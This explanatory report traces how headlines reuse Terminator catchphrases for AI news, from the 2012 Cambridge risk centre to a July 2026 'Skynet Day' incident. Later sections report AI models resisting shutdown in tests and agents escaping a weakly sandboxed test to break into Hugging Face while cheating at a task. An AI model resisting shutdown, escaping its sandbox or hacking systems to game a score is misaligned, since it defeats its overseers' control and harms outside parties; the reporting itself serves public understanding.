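# "I'll be back" and "Hasta la vista, baby": Terminator catchphrases in headlines about AI

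## What the two lines mean in the films

*The Terminator* is a series of American science-fiction films about a war between people and machines. James Cameron directed and co-wrote the first two, *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), and Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a human-looking machine in both. Two of his lines, "I'll be back" and "Hasta la vista, baby", became catchphrases. Journalists use them too, often in headlines about robots and artificial intelligence. In this report, a catchphrase pun is a headline or opening line that reuses either phrase, whole or altered, for a new subject.

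A pun on a line from the *Terminator* films can frame a story, which means making some features of an event stand out so that readers easily interpret it one way. In this case, the interpretation is that machines turn on the people who built them. That is a fair summary of the films but a poor one of the two scenes that made the lines famous, a difference that anyone who last saw them decades ago could easily miss.

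### Skynet and the Terminator

The enemy in both films is Skynet, a computer network that the company Cyberdyne Systems builds to run the defences of the United States. In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains that the network "got smart", came to see all humans as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It starts a nuclear war, and its machines hunt the survivors.

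The second film adds dates and a trigger for the nuclear war. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, takes over strategic decisions from people and becomes self-aware on August 29. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet attacks Russia with nuclear missiles, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States.

In the British Film Institute interview *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, Cameron recalled that nuclear war had seemed to him "very possible, even likely", and that the people around him had seemed delusional for ignoring it. Researchers now use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Skynet is a fictional example of such a risk from a machine.

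By 2029 the human resistance, led by John Connor, is close to victory, so Skynet sends a Terminator back to 1984 to kill John's mother, Sarah, before she gives birth to him. The Terminator is a machine with a metal skeleton covered in living tissue, which lets it pass for a man. Schwarzenegger, who plays it, has only 17 lines in the film, fewer than a hundred words. Cameron told the BFI that the character owes as much to the relentless killers of 1970s slasher films as to science fiction.

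In the 1991 film, Schwarzenegger plays another Terminator of the same model, but the resistance has reprogrammed this one and sent it back to protect John, now a boy in Los Angeles. Skynet has sent a newer machine to kill him, the T-1000, which is made of liquid metal and can take the shape of other people. Schwarzenegger's Terminator has to obey John, who forbids it to kill anyone. After the T-1000 is destroyed, the Terminator asks Sarah to lower it into a vat of molten steel so that nobody can build Skynet from its parts.

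### "I'll be back"

The Terminator says "I'll be back" about an hour into the first film, according to Time's *Top 10 James Cameron Moments* (2009). The police are holding Sarah and Reese inside a station. The Terminator walks up to the front desk, says it is a friend of Sarah Connor and asks to see her. The sergeant refuses and tells it to wait on a bench. The Terminator looks over the counter and the room, says the line in a flat voice and walks out. Moments later it drives a car through the front of the building, wrecks the desk and goes from room to room with an assault rifle and a shotgun.

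Nobody planned for "I'll be back" to become famous. The script had "I'll come back", and Cameron changed it to "I'll be back" while shooting the scene. In the Netflix documentary *Arnold*, he said he had meant the line at face value, as "No problem, I'll come back", according to Gulf News' *James Cameron recalls in actor’s documentary that the line wasn’t meant to*.

Schwarzenegger then objected to the contraction and asked to say "I will be back". In his memoir, quoted in GamesRadar's *Arnie wanted to change Ill be back line*, he argued that the full form would sound "more machine-like and menacing". He has also said that he found "I'll" hard to pronounce, and Film Stories' *Arnold Schwarzenegger* adds that contractions felt unnatural to him as a native German speaker. Cameron refused, told him to leave the writing to the writer, and offered him as many takes as he liked.

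Cameron was probably right to prefer the contraction. "I will be back" sounds like a threat, while "I'll be back" is something anyone might say when leaving. The scene depends on this because the sergeant thinks a polite visitor is giving up for the day, and the audience knows he isn't.

Even so, Cameron was surprised that first-time audiences laughed. He had expected a laugh only from people seeing the film again, who would know about the car. "Somehow, people had already gotten the fact that this guy was this bulldozer," he said in remarks that Far Out's *I’ll be back* reprints. They knew that something bad was coming, but not what. So the line worked as a joke about a massacre from the film's first showings.

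"I'll be back" soon became associated more with Schwarzenegger than with the Terminator. Film Stories recounts that a stranger in Central Park told him to "say the line", that others followed, and that he then said it to the villain of his next action film, *Commando* (1985). He has used the line or a variation in six films outside the Terminator series, including *The Running Man* (1987), in which the villain replies, "Only in a rerun."

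*Terminator 2* then reversed the meaning of "I'll be back". Police have surrounded the Cyberdyne building with Sarah and John inside. The Terminator tells them to stay where they are, says the line, then drives a truck through the front entrance to get them out. Cameron restaged the 1984 gag almost exactly, but this time the people inside want the machine to come back. Film Stories describes the line, a veiled threat in the first film, as a moment of reassurance in the second.

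Screenwriters kept changing the wording in later films, as some headline writers have since done. Schwarzenegger says "I might be back" in *The 6th Day* (2000), "She'll be back" in *Terminator 3* (2003) and "I won't be back" in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019).

### "Hasta la vista, baby"

The second line belongs only to the protector. Midway through *Terminator 2*, as John, Sarah and the Terminator drive out of the city, Sarah tells the machine to keep its speed down. It replies "Affirmative", and John decides to teach it how people talk. He tells it to say "no problemo", to use "eat me" on someone with an attitude, and to brush someone off with "hasta la vista, baby". The Terminator repeats the last phrase without expression.

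The Terminator uses the lesson almost an hour later in the film, after liquid nitrogen has frozen the T-1000 solid. It raises a gun, says "Hasta la vista", pauses, adds "baby", and shatters its enemy with a single shot. In *Terminator 2*, an essay for the Australian screen museum ACMI, Maria Lewis (2020) compares this to a callback in stand-up comedy, a punchline that refers to a joke from earlier in the set. Viewers saw the lesson in the car and can enjoy the Terminator's progress.

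The T-1000 survives the shot. Its pieces thaw and merge, the machine re-forms, and the chase resumes until it falls into the molten steel. Cameron had wanted such a scene for years. He told the BFI that his first outline for the 1984 film included a second robot whose scattered "bits and globs" would crawl back together after an explosion.

*Hasta la vista* means roughly "until the next sight", or "see you later". It is an everyday farewell that assumes another meeting, so the literal meaning fits the scene, where one follows within minutes. English speakers who quote the film usually mean a permanent goodbye instead.

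"Hasta la vista, baby" was already in circulation when Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, put it in the script. Lewis writes that the two had been signing off to each other with "hasta la vista" for years. The comedian Bob Hope said the version with "baby" to Raquel Welch on her television special in 1970. Jody Watley sang it in "Looking for a New Love" in 1987, and the rapper Tone Lōc used it in "Wild Thing" in 1988. John Connor is passing on slang that a Los Angeles boy his age could have heard on the radio.

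The dub made for Spain replaced "Hasta la vista, baby" with "Sayonara, baby", because a Spanish goodbye would not have stood out in a film dubbed into Spanish. The Japanese word caught on, and a robber in the Spanish series *Money Heist* says "Sayonara, baby" when quoting the Terminator. The English subtitles change it back to "Hasta la vista".

In her 1995 essay *Mock Spanish*, the linguistic anthropologist Jane Hill criticizes "Hasta la vista, baby" as a prime example of the joke Spanish that English speakers in the United States use among themselves. Hill argues that such phrases send two messages. The open one is that the speaker is witty and streetwise, while the other, which speakers deny, is about people whose language is Spanish. She says listeners can only get the joke of using a polite farewell as an insult if they have in mind a stock figure of a Spanish speaker who says such things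 insincerely.

Hill has good material in the film. John teaches the Spanish phrase along with "eat me" and "dickwad". In the final scene he says "Adios" as he throws the severed arm of the 1984 Terminator into the molten steel, whereas the good Terminator says a plain English "Goodbye" to the humans.

Hill's strongest claim, that the joke is impossible without the stereotype, is harder to accept. A killing machine trying out a teenager's slang in a flat voice is funny on its own, and much of the later laugh comes from remembering the lesson. The Spanish dub partly tests the argument. Its translators kept the joke by using another foreign goodbye, "sayonara", which suggests that some of the humor comes from the phrase being foreign. The dub cannot show whether any of it comes from contempt, because "sayonara" may carry a stereotype of its own.

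The speaker matters most for understanding the puns, and Skynet says neither line in the two famous scenes. It has no voice in the first two films and first appears on screen in *Terminator Salvation* (2009), where it says a rarely quoted variation on "I'll be back". In the police station, a machine that Skynet sent to kill says "I'll be back". A machine that people have reprogrammed says "Hasta la vista, baby", a phrase a child taught it, as it shoots Skynet's own weapon to defend that child. A headline in which a robot says this line to humanity reverses the roles in the scene.

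### Two lines in general use

Both phrases were all-purpose jokes long before journalists used them in headlines about chatbots. In 2005 the American Film Institute asked a jury of 1,500 film artists, critics and historians to choose the hundred most memorable quotations in American cinema. "I'll be back" came 37th and "Hasta la vista, baby" 76th. One criterion was whether viewers use a line "in their own lives and situations", as they do with both of these. "I'll be back" has kept its standing, and *42 Years Later, The Terminator's Most Famous Line Is Still The Greatest* (Roberts, 2026) ranks it above every other quotation in science-fiction film.

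Politicians took up the second line almost at once. Hill notes that during the 1992 US presidential campaign, Schwarzenegger appeared in support of George Bush and used the line to threaten Bush's opponents. Bush occasionally used it himself, as did both candidates in a later race for a Senate seat in Texas. Neither these political uses nor the variants Hill collected from everyday American speech, such as "Hasta la pasta" and "Hasta la bye-bye", had anything to do with computers.

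The best-known political use came thirty years later, on July 20, 2022, when Boris Johnson answered his last Prime Minister's Questions in the British House of Commons. Cyprus Mail's *Hasta la vista baby says Johnson as he exits parliament* (2022) reports that a revolt in his own party over a string of scandals had forced him to announce his resignation earlier that month. According to Hansard (2022), the official record, he described his mission as "largely accomplished—for now", thanked the Speaker, the staff and his colleagues, and closed with "And hasta la vista, baby." Applause followed. A few minutes earlier, a Conservative member had used another film quotation to ask for hospital funding, "Show me the money", which is number 25 on the American list.

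The Cyprus Mail called Johnson's exit line "enigmatic", which the phrase's two meanings explain. In the film, the winner says it before pulling the trigger, so it was an odd choice for a man whose own side had just removed him. The Spanish means "until we meet again", which fits much better with "for now". A writer in the New Statesman took it in the Spanish sense and was reminded of the other catchphrase, "I'll be back".

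## How headlines reuse the lines for robots, shutdowns and returns

Boris Johnson kept the words of "Hasta la vista, baby" and changed only the speaker. Headline writers do the same or swap a word. To get the joke, readers have to recognise the line, notice the change and remember what happens next in the film.

Almost everybody knows "I'll be back" and "Hasta la vista, baby", so a headline can use either line without needing room to explain it.

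"Hasta la vista, baby" is easier to adapt than "I'll be back". It works as a phrase template, a known phrase with one slot that a writer can refill. A writer can replace "baby" with another name, as in "Hasta la vista, [someone]", and English readers will still recognize Schwarzenegger's line from the three Spanish words. "I'll be back" has no such slot, and its words are so common that changing one may lose the reference altogether. The screenwriters who came up with "She'll be back" had an audience that had already paid to see a Terminator film. A journalist is safer keeping the line whole and giving it a new speaker or subject. A 2019 BBC article about AI opens with the unaltered line.

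Taken literally, "Hasta la vista, baby" is a goodbye and "I'll be back" is a promise to return. They sound threatening only to readers who remember the car coming through the front of the police station or the gun pointed at the T-1000. A journalist can therefore use the lines to suggest that machines are about to kill people without saying so or finding a scientist to back it up.

### "Hasta la vista, humanity"

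In 2012, the British newspaper Metro ran the headline *Hasta la vista, humanity... Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?* when Cambridge academics announced a research centre on risks of human extinction. A blog reposted the full text with the headline and Metro's original web address.

The writer replaced "baby" with "humanity", which turns the line into a threat from robots to the human race. In *Terminator 2*, the protector says it to the T-1000 while defending a human child. The headline alone could be read as the newspaper's own farewell to everybody, but the next sentence is about robots wiping out mankind, and the picture caption includes a question about whether robots will "read the last rites for humankind".

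The headline gives "Hasta la vista, baby", a line spoken by the protector of 1991, to the killer of 1984. Schwarzenegger played both machines, and it is easy to forget that they had opposite orders, so few readers are likely to have minded. The headline also depends on the English sense of the phrase as a final goodbye, since the literal meaning, "see you later", would not fit a threat to wipe out humanity.

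Metro's headline both puns on a catchphrase and names the film. Its second half mentions the Terminators and states the threat that the first half only implies. Other writers use only the pun or only the name, and their choice affects how much they have to explain and defend.

The remaining examples come from web searches for the two lines and for news about robots, chatbots and AI laws. The searches found few puns on the lines in stories about shutdowns and policy, and no count of such puns. The examples can therefore show how writers use the lines, but not how often.

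### Robots

In October 2026, Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, got rid of most of its outdated F.02 robots by having them jump into molten steel, and made a promotional video of it with Schwarzenegger. This gave headline writers an unusually good opportunity to reuse the lines.

Dexter (2026) covered the story on the Russian technology site iXBT under the headline *Hasta la vista, robot. Шварценеггер отправил гуманоидных роботов в расплавленную сталь*. The Russian part means "Schwarzenegger sent humanoid robots into molten steel". Figure had asked the public for send-off ideas, and Schwarzenegger suggested the furnace. In the video, he walks one robot to it in protective gear and announces, "Figure 2 has been decommissioned."

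Dexter uses the same template as Metro, but this time the target is a machine, as in the film. The speaker is different, because Schwarzenegger now appears as himself, a human disposing of robots. The line is still in the wrong scene. In *Terminator 2*, the Terminator says it when he shoots, and his farewell above the molten steel is "Goodbye".

Futurism, an American technology site, put the label "Hasta La Vista" above the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Horde of Obsolete Humanoid Robots Made to Hurl Themselves Into Vat*. The label omits "baby" and puts nothing in its place. It doesn't need a replacement because the headline makes clear what happened, even to readers who miss the joke.

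Both puns refer to Figure disposing of its old robots, not to a robot uprising. According to Dexter, the company found it impractical to support two generations at once. It could not throw the old ones away because they contained proprietary parts, and dismantling them would have taken engineers off a future model. So Figure trained the robots to jump into molten steel, using inflatable cushions in San Jose and modeling the jumps on those of stunt performers. Several plants in the United States and Mexico turned the company down, partly because of the robots' lithium-ion batteries, before a foundry in Imatra, Finland, agreed. Wilkins reports that the team had 24 hours and six melts to get the shots, with about 20 minutes per melt before a crust formed on the steel.

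"Hasta la vista" suits this story because something is ending. The Terminator says it as he finishes off an opponent, and the end of the phrase is a natural place to name whoever or whatever is on the way out, whether an enemy, a retired product or a cancelled service. The phrase can be used without any threat to humanity. In the iXBT story, that threat appears only as a second joke, in a subheading that advises against showing the video in the event of a machine uprising.

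Other writers named the film instead. *'T2' IRL* (Charles, 2026) covered the same stunt for BroBible under a headline in which the company orders its robots to "Self-Terminate". That also quotes the film, where the Terminator tells Sarah that it "cannot self-terminate", so she has to lower it into the steel. Far fewer people know that line, and many readers would have missed the reference without "T2" in front of it.

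A headline can also use the film's name for a story that looks nothing like a scene from it. *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an article for the Indian news agency IANS, starts with a viral video from China of a dancing robot that hit a boy in the face. It adds a reported warning by the AI company Anthropic that AI could start building its own successor. Bhattacharya says that the two items "may remind people" of the film, but concedes that mixing them with science fiction "may be preposterous". Jatin Gandhi, a journalist whom Bhattacharya interviewed about AI and disinformation, joked that the threat could grow "and there won't even be an Arnold Schwarzenegger", a reference to the actor's role as a protector.

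### Shutdowns

TechRadar's *Facebook chatbots creating their own language is not ‘hasta la vista’ for us… yet* (2017) uses the catchphrase in a pun about a shutdown. Facebook researchers had set chatbots to bargain with one another over virtual items. The chatbots drifted into repetitive, broken English that looked like nonsense to outsiders, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

The film suits this story better than most because both involve machines learning to talk. TechRadar opens with the scene in which John Connor teaches the Terminator slang. Its subheading adds "and your dictionary" to another of Schwarzenegger's lines, the demand for a biker's clothes, boots and motorcycle. A 3D version of *Terminator 2* was due in cinemas that month, which was another reason to think of the film.

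TechRadar then rejects the frightening tabloid version, in which researchers rushed to unplug the machines to stop them from becoming sentient. It says the researchers just weren't interested in where the experiment was heading and restarted the system.

The headline already contains part of that correction. The writer uses "hasta la vista" as a noun meaning "the end" and denies that the end has come, but weakens the denial with "yet". A reader who sees only the headline still pictures machines saying goodbye to people, when in fact people switched off the chatbots.

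Some AI models have resisted being switched off in shutdown tests. Computerworld called this "OpenAI's Skynet moment" in a 2025 headline. VICE also covered the tests, under the headline "Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong, But That Doesn't Make Me Feel Better". Both headlines refer to the films without quoting either catchphrase.

The names fit these tests better than the catchphrases do. Skynet starts its war because its operators try to shut it down, and VICE makes this comparison, saying Cameron got "one thing right". The catchphrases come from scenes that have nothing to do with an off switch. "I'll be back" would work as a joke about a system that somebody has unplugged and might restart, but it doesn't fit a system that blocks its own shutdown, because that system never leaves.

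Names also fit into a sentence more easily than catchphrases. A catchphrase needs a speaker and, in the case of "Hasta la vista", a listener, which is awkward when the news is a laboratory result. "Skynet" and "Terminator" can go in front of almost any noun. In the Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) describe "Skynet Day" as new shorthand for July 22, 2026, after an OpenAI system broke into the servers of another AI company. They also recall that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules.

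A comparison to Skynet by name can be checked. Kellman and Bahr put Skynet in their headline, and later in the article they say that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". A pun like "Hasta la vista, humanity" makes no definite claim about Skynet, so its writer has nothing to correct.

### Returns

"I'll be back" suits anything that someone in authority has refused or suspended. In the police station, the sergeant turns the Terminator away, and it leaves quietly, then returns by force. The line includes no date or reason, so headline writers can use it for a banned product, a defeated bill or a dismissed executive before anyone knows whether the return will happen.

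Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI fits this pattern closely. The board had removed him as chief executive in November 2023, and his last replacement, Emmett Shear, held the job for 72 hours. Fortune's November 22 headline began "Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO", while the trade site Inside Telecom chose "I'll Be Back". In the film, the people who turn the Terminator away fare badly when he returns, and Inside Telecom described a similar outcome at OpenAI, writing that the "gang of four who threw him out are gone". However, its own list of the new board includes one of the four, Adam D'Angelo.

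That piece also imagines a Netflix film about the affair and suggests Tom Cruise for the lead. It mentions neither Schwarzenegger nor killer machines, even though the company in the story makes AI. The line has become a general way to announce a comeback.

The connection is looser still in Fox News' *FoxNews AI Newsletter* (2025). The April 19 issue put the label "I'LL BE BACK" on an item about James Cameron, who had changed his view of AI and now thought Hollywood should embrace it in some ways. The item doesn't involve a departure or a return. Most of the newsletter's capitalized labels, such as "ROBOT MILKS COWS", just describe the news, but this one quotes *The Terminator*, which Cameron co-wrote and directed. Any reader who took it as a threat would have been misled, because Cameron had become more favorable to AI.

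Relaunched chatbots look like ideal material for the same line, yet some writers preferred the language of death and resurrection. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in March 2016 after it began posting racist messages, and then briefly restored it. The headline on SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s chatbot Tay is brought back to life* (2016) adds that within hours the chatbot was "killed a second time". In 2023 a Microsoft executive hinted that Sydney, the unruly early personality of the company's Bing chatbot, might one day return. That is about as close as a company gets to saying "I'll be back", but the headline was Gizmodo's *Back From the Dead?*

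Miami New Times' *The Miami Herald Bot Is Back, Baby* sounds like both catchphrases run together, but it is hard to count as a Terminator pun. The article is about an automated reporter that reappeared on a newspaper's website after about 255 days. "Back, baby" is a common boast, and the article also uses "It hath risen" and "respawned", which come from scripture and video games.

"I'll be back" presents a return as the speaker's own plan, while "brought back to life" means that somebody else caused it. The second phrase is more accurate for Tay, since Microsoft took the chatbot down and restored it.

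That difference is useful to political campaigners. During 2025, Republicans in the US Congress tried to override state laws on AI, a step known as preemption, and the Senate rejected the plan by 99 votes to 1. In November, House leaders looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposed the plan, responded with *ALERT* (2025), a press release headed "Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition".

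Calling the measure a zombie suits an opponent better than quoting the Terminator would, because a zombie should have stayed dead, has no ideas of its own, and was raised by someone who can be blamed. The group's director, Sacha Haworth, accused technology executives and their allies in Congress of "resurrecting" the measure. "I'll be back" would have fairly summarised the position of the bill's supporters, who had made clear that they meant to try again, but it would have lent the bill some of Schwarzenegger's swagger. The press release also reprints a Punchbowl News report on the same manoeuvre, which used the much kinder phrase "If at first you don't succeed…"

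## How coverage links real AI to Skynet: two cases

Metro's "Hasta la vista, humanity" headline was about three people who wanted to start a research centre, not about anything a machine had done. Journalists also brought up the *Terminator* films in July 2026, when AI agents did break into another company's servers. In both cases, we can compare the event with what the film reference added to it.

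### Cambridge, November 2012

On November 25, 2012, the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to study technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped found Skype. They planned for it to cover biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence".

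Most of the announcement is about AI, although the word "even" makes it sound like an afterthought. It opens with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965 and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Price and Tallinn then discuss how such a machine might leave people behind, while biotechnology and climate change get only a mention. Journalists who led with intelligent machines were following the university's emphasis, although the film it had mentioned was *2001*, not *The Terminator*.

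Many of them differed from the university on the kind of danger. Price compared people's future position with that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans are hostile to them. Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), whose headline mentions no film, includes a similar comparison with other animals. Skynet is a poor match for this scenario because it sees people as a threat and sets out to kill them.

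SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) covers both malicious machines and indifferent ones. It explains Skynet's attempt to wipe out mankind, then quotes Price on "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The headline mentions only the Terminator, so anyone who read no further would have come away with the idea of malicious machines.

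The list of risks also shrank in some coverage. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described the centre's task as studying the risk of robots taking over the world "Terminator style". *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, in the Manchester student newspaper The Mancunion, reported a nickname for the centre but did list the other risks. The Independent didn't use the films and illustrated Legge (2012), *Will machines kill mankind?*, with a Toyota robot playing the violin, which makes the question somewhat less menacing.

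Wendy Grossman, a technology columnist, complained that same week in net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012) that everyone was focusing on "KILLER ROBOTS". Grossman had just taken part in a radio discussion of the centre, and it too had focused on killer robots. Grossman considered synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, a much more immediate danger.

Grossman did think that one kind of killer machine, the autonomous weapon, was a real threat. Such weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, and Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on them the week before. They don't need superhuman intelligence or hostility toward humans. A Terminator picture would have suited a story about these weapons better than the Cambridge story.

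### How many stories used the Terminator

The only figures on this coverage come from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. A member collected press stories in a 2012 post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, and remarked on the number of *Terminator 2* photos. A reader then checked 16 stories and found that eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned Terminator in the text. Only one had neither a Terminator picture nor a mention of Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

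The exception was the New Scientist article by Coghlan (2012), *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, which lists robots that escape human control alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. So it was possible to report the announcement, robots included, without mentioning the films. The Guardian came close, as Rees's article used no science fiction and only the header above it mentioned Terminator.

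These numbers are weak evidence about the press as a whole. One reader counted them from stories that a forum member had chosen, possibly because they were striking. Google News listed 119 sources at the time. The post now links to only six individual stories, so the count would be hard to repeat.

The reader was also counting pictures and mentions, which are different from catchphrase puns. Besides Metro's headline, the coverage may have included a pun on the radio. Another commenter on the same post recalled a segment of about thirty seconds on NPR's *Morning Edition* that included a clip of "Hasta la vista, baby", but that comment is the only evidence for the broadcast.

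Another radio interview is easier to check because WNYC Studios published a transcript. Brooke Gladstone's conversation with Rees opens with a clip from the 1984 film in which Kyle Reese explains to Sarah Connor that the Terminator is "part man, part machine". When Gladstone asked Rees for his lowest-probability existential risk, he named the danger that the clip had introduced. He said he hoped "the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability", but added that he didn't know.

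### What the founders wanted

Price had anticipated this problem in the university's announcement, where he admitted that some of the ideas could seem "the stuff of science fiction". He argued that this was dangerous because people might leave the risks out of "serious" investigation even if they were real. He wanted Cambridge to give the subject some academic respectability.

It is hard to see how a picture of Schwarzenegger helped with that, but the founders did want publicity. A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, commenting on the LessWrong post, described the coverage as the result of a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". The commenter was in touch with the Cambridge group but had no official role in it, so this is informed opinion, not an admission by the founders. The commenter also thought it was good that the term "existential risk" was getting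 out at all.

Rees seems to have accepted the bargain. When Gladstone told him that journalists love nothing more than stories about imminent destruction, he replied, "Especially when you can have illustrations of robots from science fiction movies". Gladstone admitted having fallen for it and agreed that the likelihood of a disaster has little to do with how much coverage it gets. Rees saw this as a reason to have the centre, because somebody had to work out which risks deserved attention when those that most appealed to journalists might be the least probable.

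Marketplace (2012), an American public radio programme, defended the comparison. Its reporter conceded that the subject sounded like the plot of the Terminator films, but pointed out that science fiction has often explored ethical questions before the technology existed. This is true of Skynet, which lets a viewer think about what happens when people hand over decisions they cannot take back, but it applies less clearly to the metal skeleton.

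A LessWrong commenter suggested that if journalists had to use Hollywood, they could at least separate the humanoid hunter-killer, which the commenter called "wholly implausible, worse than useless", from Skynet launching nuclear missiles, which was "not completely far-fetched". Someone else replied that the crude version is useful as a first step. People they had talked to started with the Terminator and moved through drones and Skynet to general AI, stopping when they lost interest.

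The compromise would rule out most catchphrase puns, because the famous lines belong to the humanoid machines.

### "Skynet Day", July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The name "Skynet Day" for July 22 refers to this incident. Fortune ran the Associated Press article about it under the headline *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026). The reporters do not say who coined the name.

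The Christian Science Monitor had already used the name Skynet in an April 2011 headline, *Calling John Connor! Skynet will destroy humanity tomorrow, sorta*. It was a joke about nothing happening when the real calendar reached the date on which Skynet comes online in the Terminator television series.

July 22 is also an odd date for "Skynet Day." In *Terminator 2*, the fatal date is when Skynet becomes self-aware, but July 22 is when people were reading about OpenAI's statement, which a photo caption with Kellman and Bahr's article dates to the day before, Tuesday, July 21. The attack began on July 11, according to the independent evaluator METR. Hugging Face reported a break-in on July 16, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI seems to have discovered only days later that its own AI was involved.

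The comparison does fit in one important way, because the software did something its makers had not intended. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denies that the agent had "gone rogue", because it had a task and found a way to cheat at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is right if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He says hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn has the stronger argument, because an instruction to pass a test does not authorise a break-in. But neither of them describes a machine that had turned against people.

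The comparison fails on motive, because Skynet fights for its survival. Scientific American reported that the agent was after hidden answers to the test. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

This is only partly reassuring, because software can cause damage while pursuing a high score without fearing death or hating anyone. A reader who treats a wish to survive as the danger sign could miss a system that shows no such wish but still breaks into a stranger's computers.

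The scale was also different from that of Skynet's attack, which kills three billion people. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

Kellman and Bahr's caveat that the films' Skynet is not imminent appears well down in their article, and editors who reprinted it differed in how much they qualified the comparison in their headlines. One American station, which filed the article under entertainment, used a headline beginning "For some, so-called 'Skynet Day'", which qualifies the name with both "for some" and "so-called". The Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News dropped both qualifications in its headline, *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, so readers who saw only a headline got very different degrees of warning.

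The article also mentions other films, and *Jurassic Park* suits the break-in better. Kellman and Bahr recall its velociraptors working out how to open a door. The owners in that story trusted a barrier too much, so the comparison draws attention to whoever built the barrier.

Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, argued that coverage of the incident had neglected this. Talking about the system as if it were a person, she wrote, shields OpenAI's "serious technical blunders" from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration. The Associated Press article partly supports her argument, since it describes the escape but leaves out that OpenAI had loosened the models' usual safeguards for the test. Some coverage did mention the blunders, though. In Scientific American, Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly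 well monitored".

### Cameron's warnings

Kellman and Bahr begin, "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us," but later say that he was unlikely to have meant *The Terminator* as a warning and that the idea reputedly came from a fever dream. Cameron, however, said in a 2023 interview, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," as reported in CTV News' *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*.

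The threat he emphasises has changed over the years. He remembered nuclear war as the fear at the time of the first film. On Skynet Day in 2011, he tweeted that "instead of machines taking over", the real threat was global warming. By 2023 he said he shared AI researchers' concerns. He has continued to warn about AI weapons while becoming more favourable to AI in film-making.

Cameron most fears an arms race. He told CTV that countries would build AI weapons because they expected their rivals to, until computers were fighting too fast for people to de-escalate. In a later Rolling Stone interview, quoted in GeekTyrant's *James Cameron Warns That a Real-Life Terminator-Style AI Apocalypse Could Be Closer*, he warned against joining AI to weapons systems, including those for a nuclear counterstrike, where there is very little time to decide.

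This describes Skynet's job in the films well, and it doesn't require Skynet's personality. The warning doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no weapons. Kellman and Bahr's military examples are closer to it. Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. They quote a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name, and reply, "Not quite." Israel's military says that its analysts independently examine the targets such systems help to identify. If so, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, though how much protection the human check gives depends on how carefully people do it. Grossman had warned in 2012 that an operator with seconds to decide will usually accept whatever the machine suggests.

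### From a possible future to a real event

Dangerous machine intelligence did not exist in 2012 and might never exist, so picture editors had nothing to photograph, and the Terminator gave them an image of it. Price said that nobody could predict a disaster with certainty, and Grossman's fellow panellists mostly agreed that there was too little evidence to predict when dangerous machine intelligence might arrive.

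By 2026 journalists were using the reference differently. An actual break-in had occurred, with a known victim, so they could present the films as predictions. In September, NPR broadcast a discussion of killer AI in the cinema, *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), under a title that ended "Hollywood saw it coming". A real event makes such a claim more persuasive, but it also leaves records. METR's investigators could read what the agents had written while working, which nobody could have done for "Hasta la vista, humanity", and they published their findings on the motive five weeks after "Skynet Day".

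## What researchers and critics say, and what studies show

AI researchers were complaining about Terminator pictures and comparisons long before "Skynet Day", though for different reasons. Some think the films make people afraid of machines that nobody knows how to build. Others expect somebody to build such machines and think the films make the danger look ridiculous. Still others care more about what people already do with present machines than about future ones.

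### Accuracy

BBC News' *Why Terminator*, which opens with "I'll be back", appeared in 2019, in the week a new Terminator film came out. Its reporter interviewed researchers who feared the film would mislead the public. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind modern AI, said the films didn't match how people were building AI systems or would build them in the foreseeable future. He thought superintelligence was very far off, and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence. He said the best systems of the day couldn't even control the body of a mouse.

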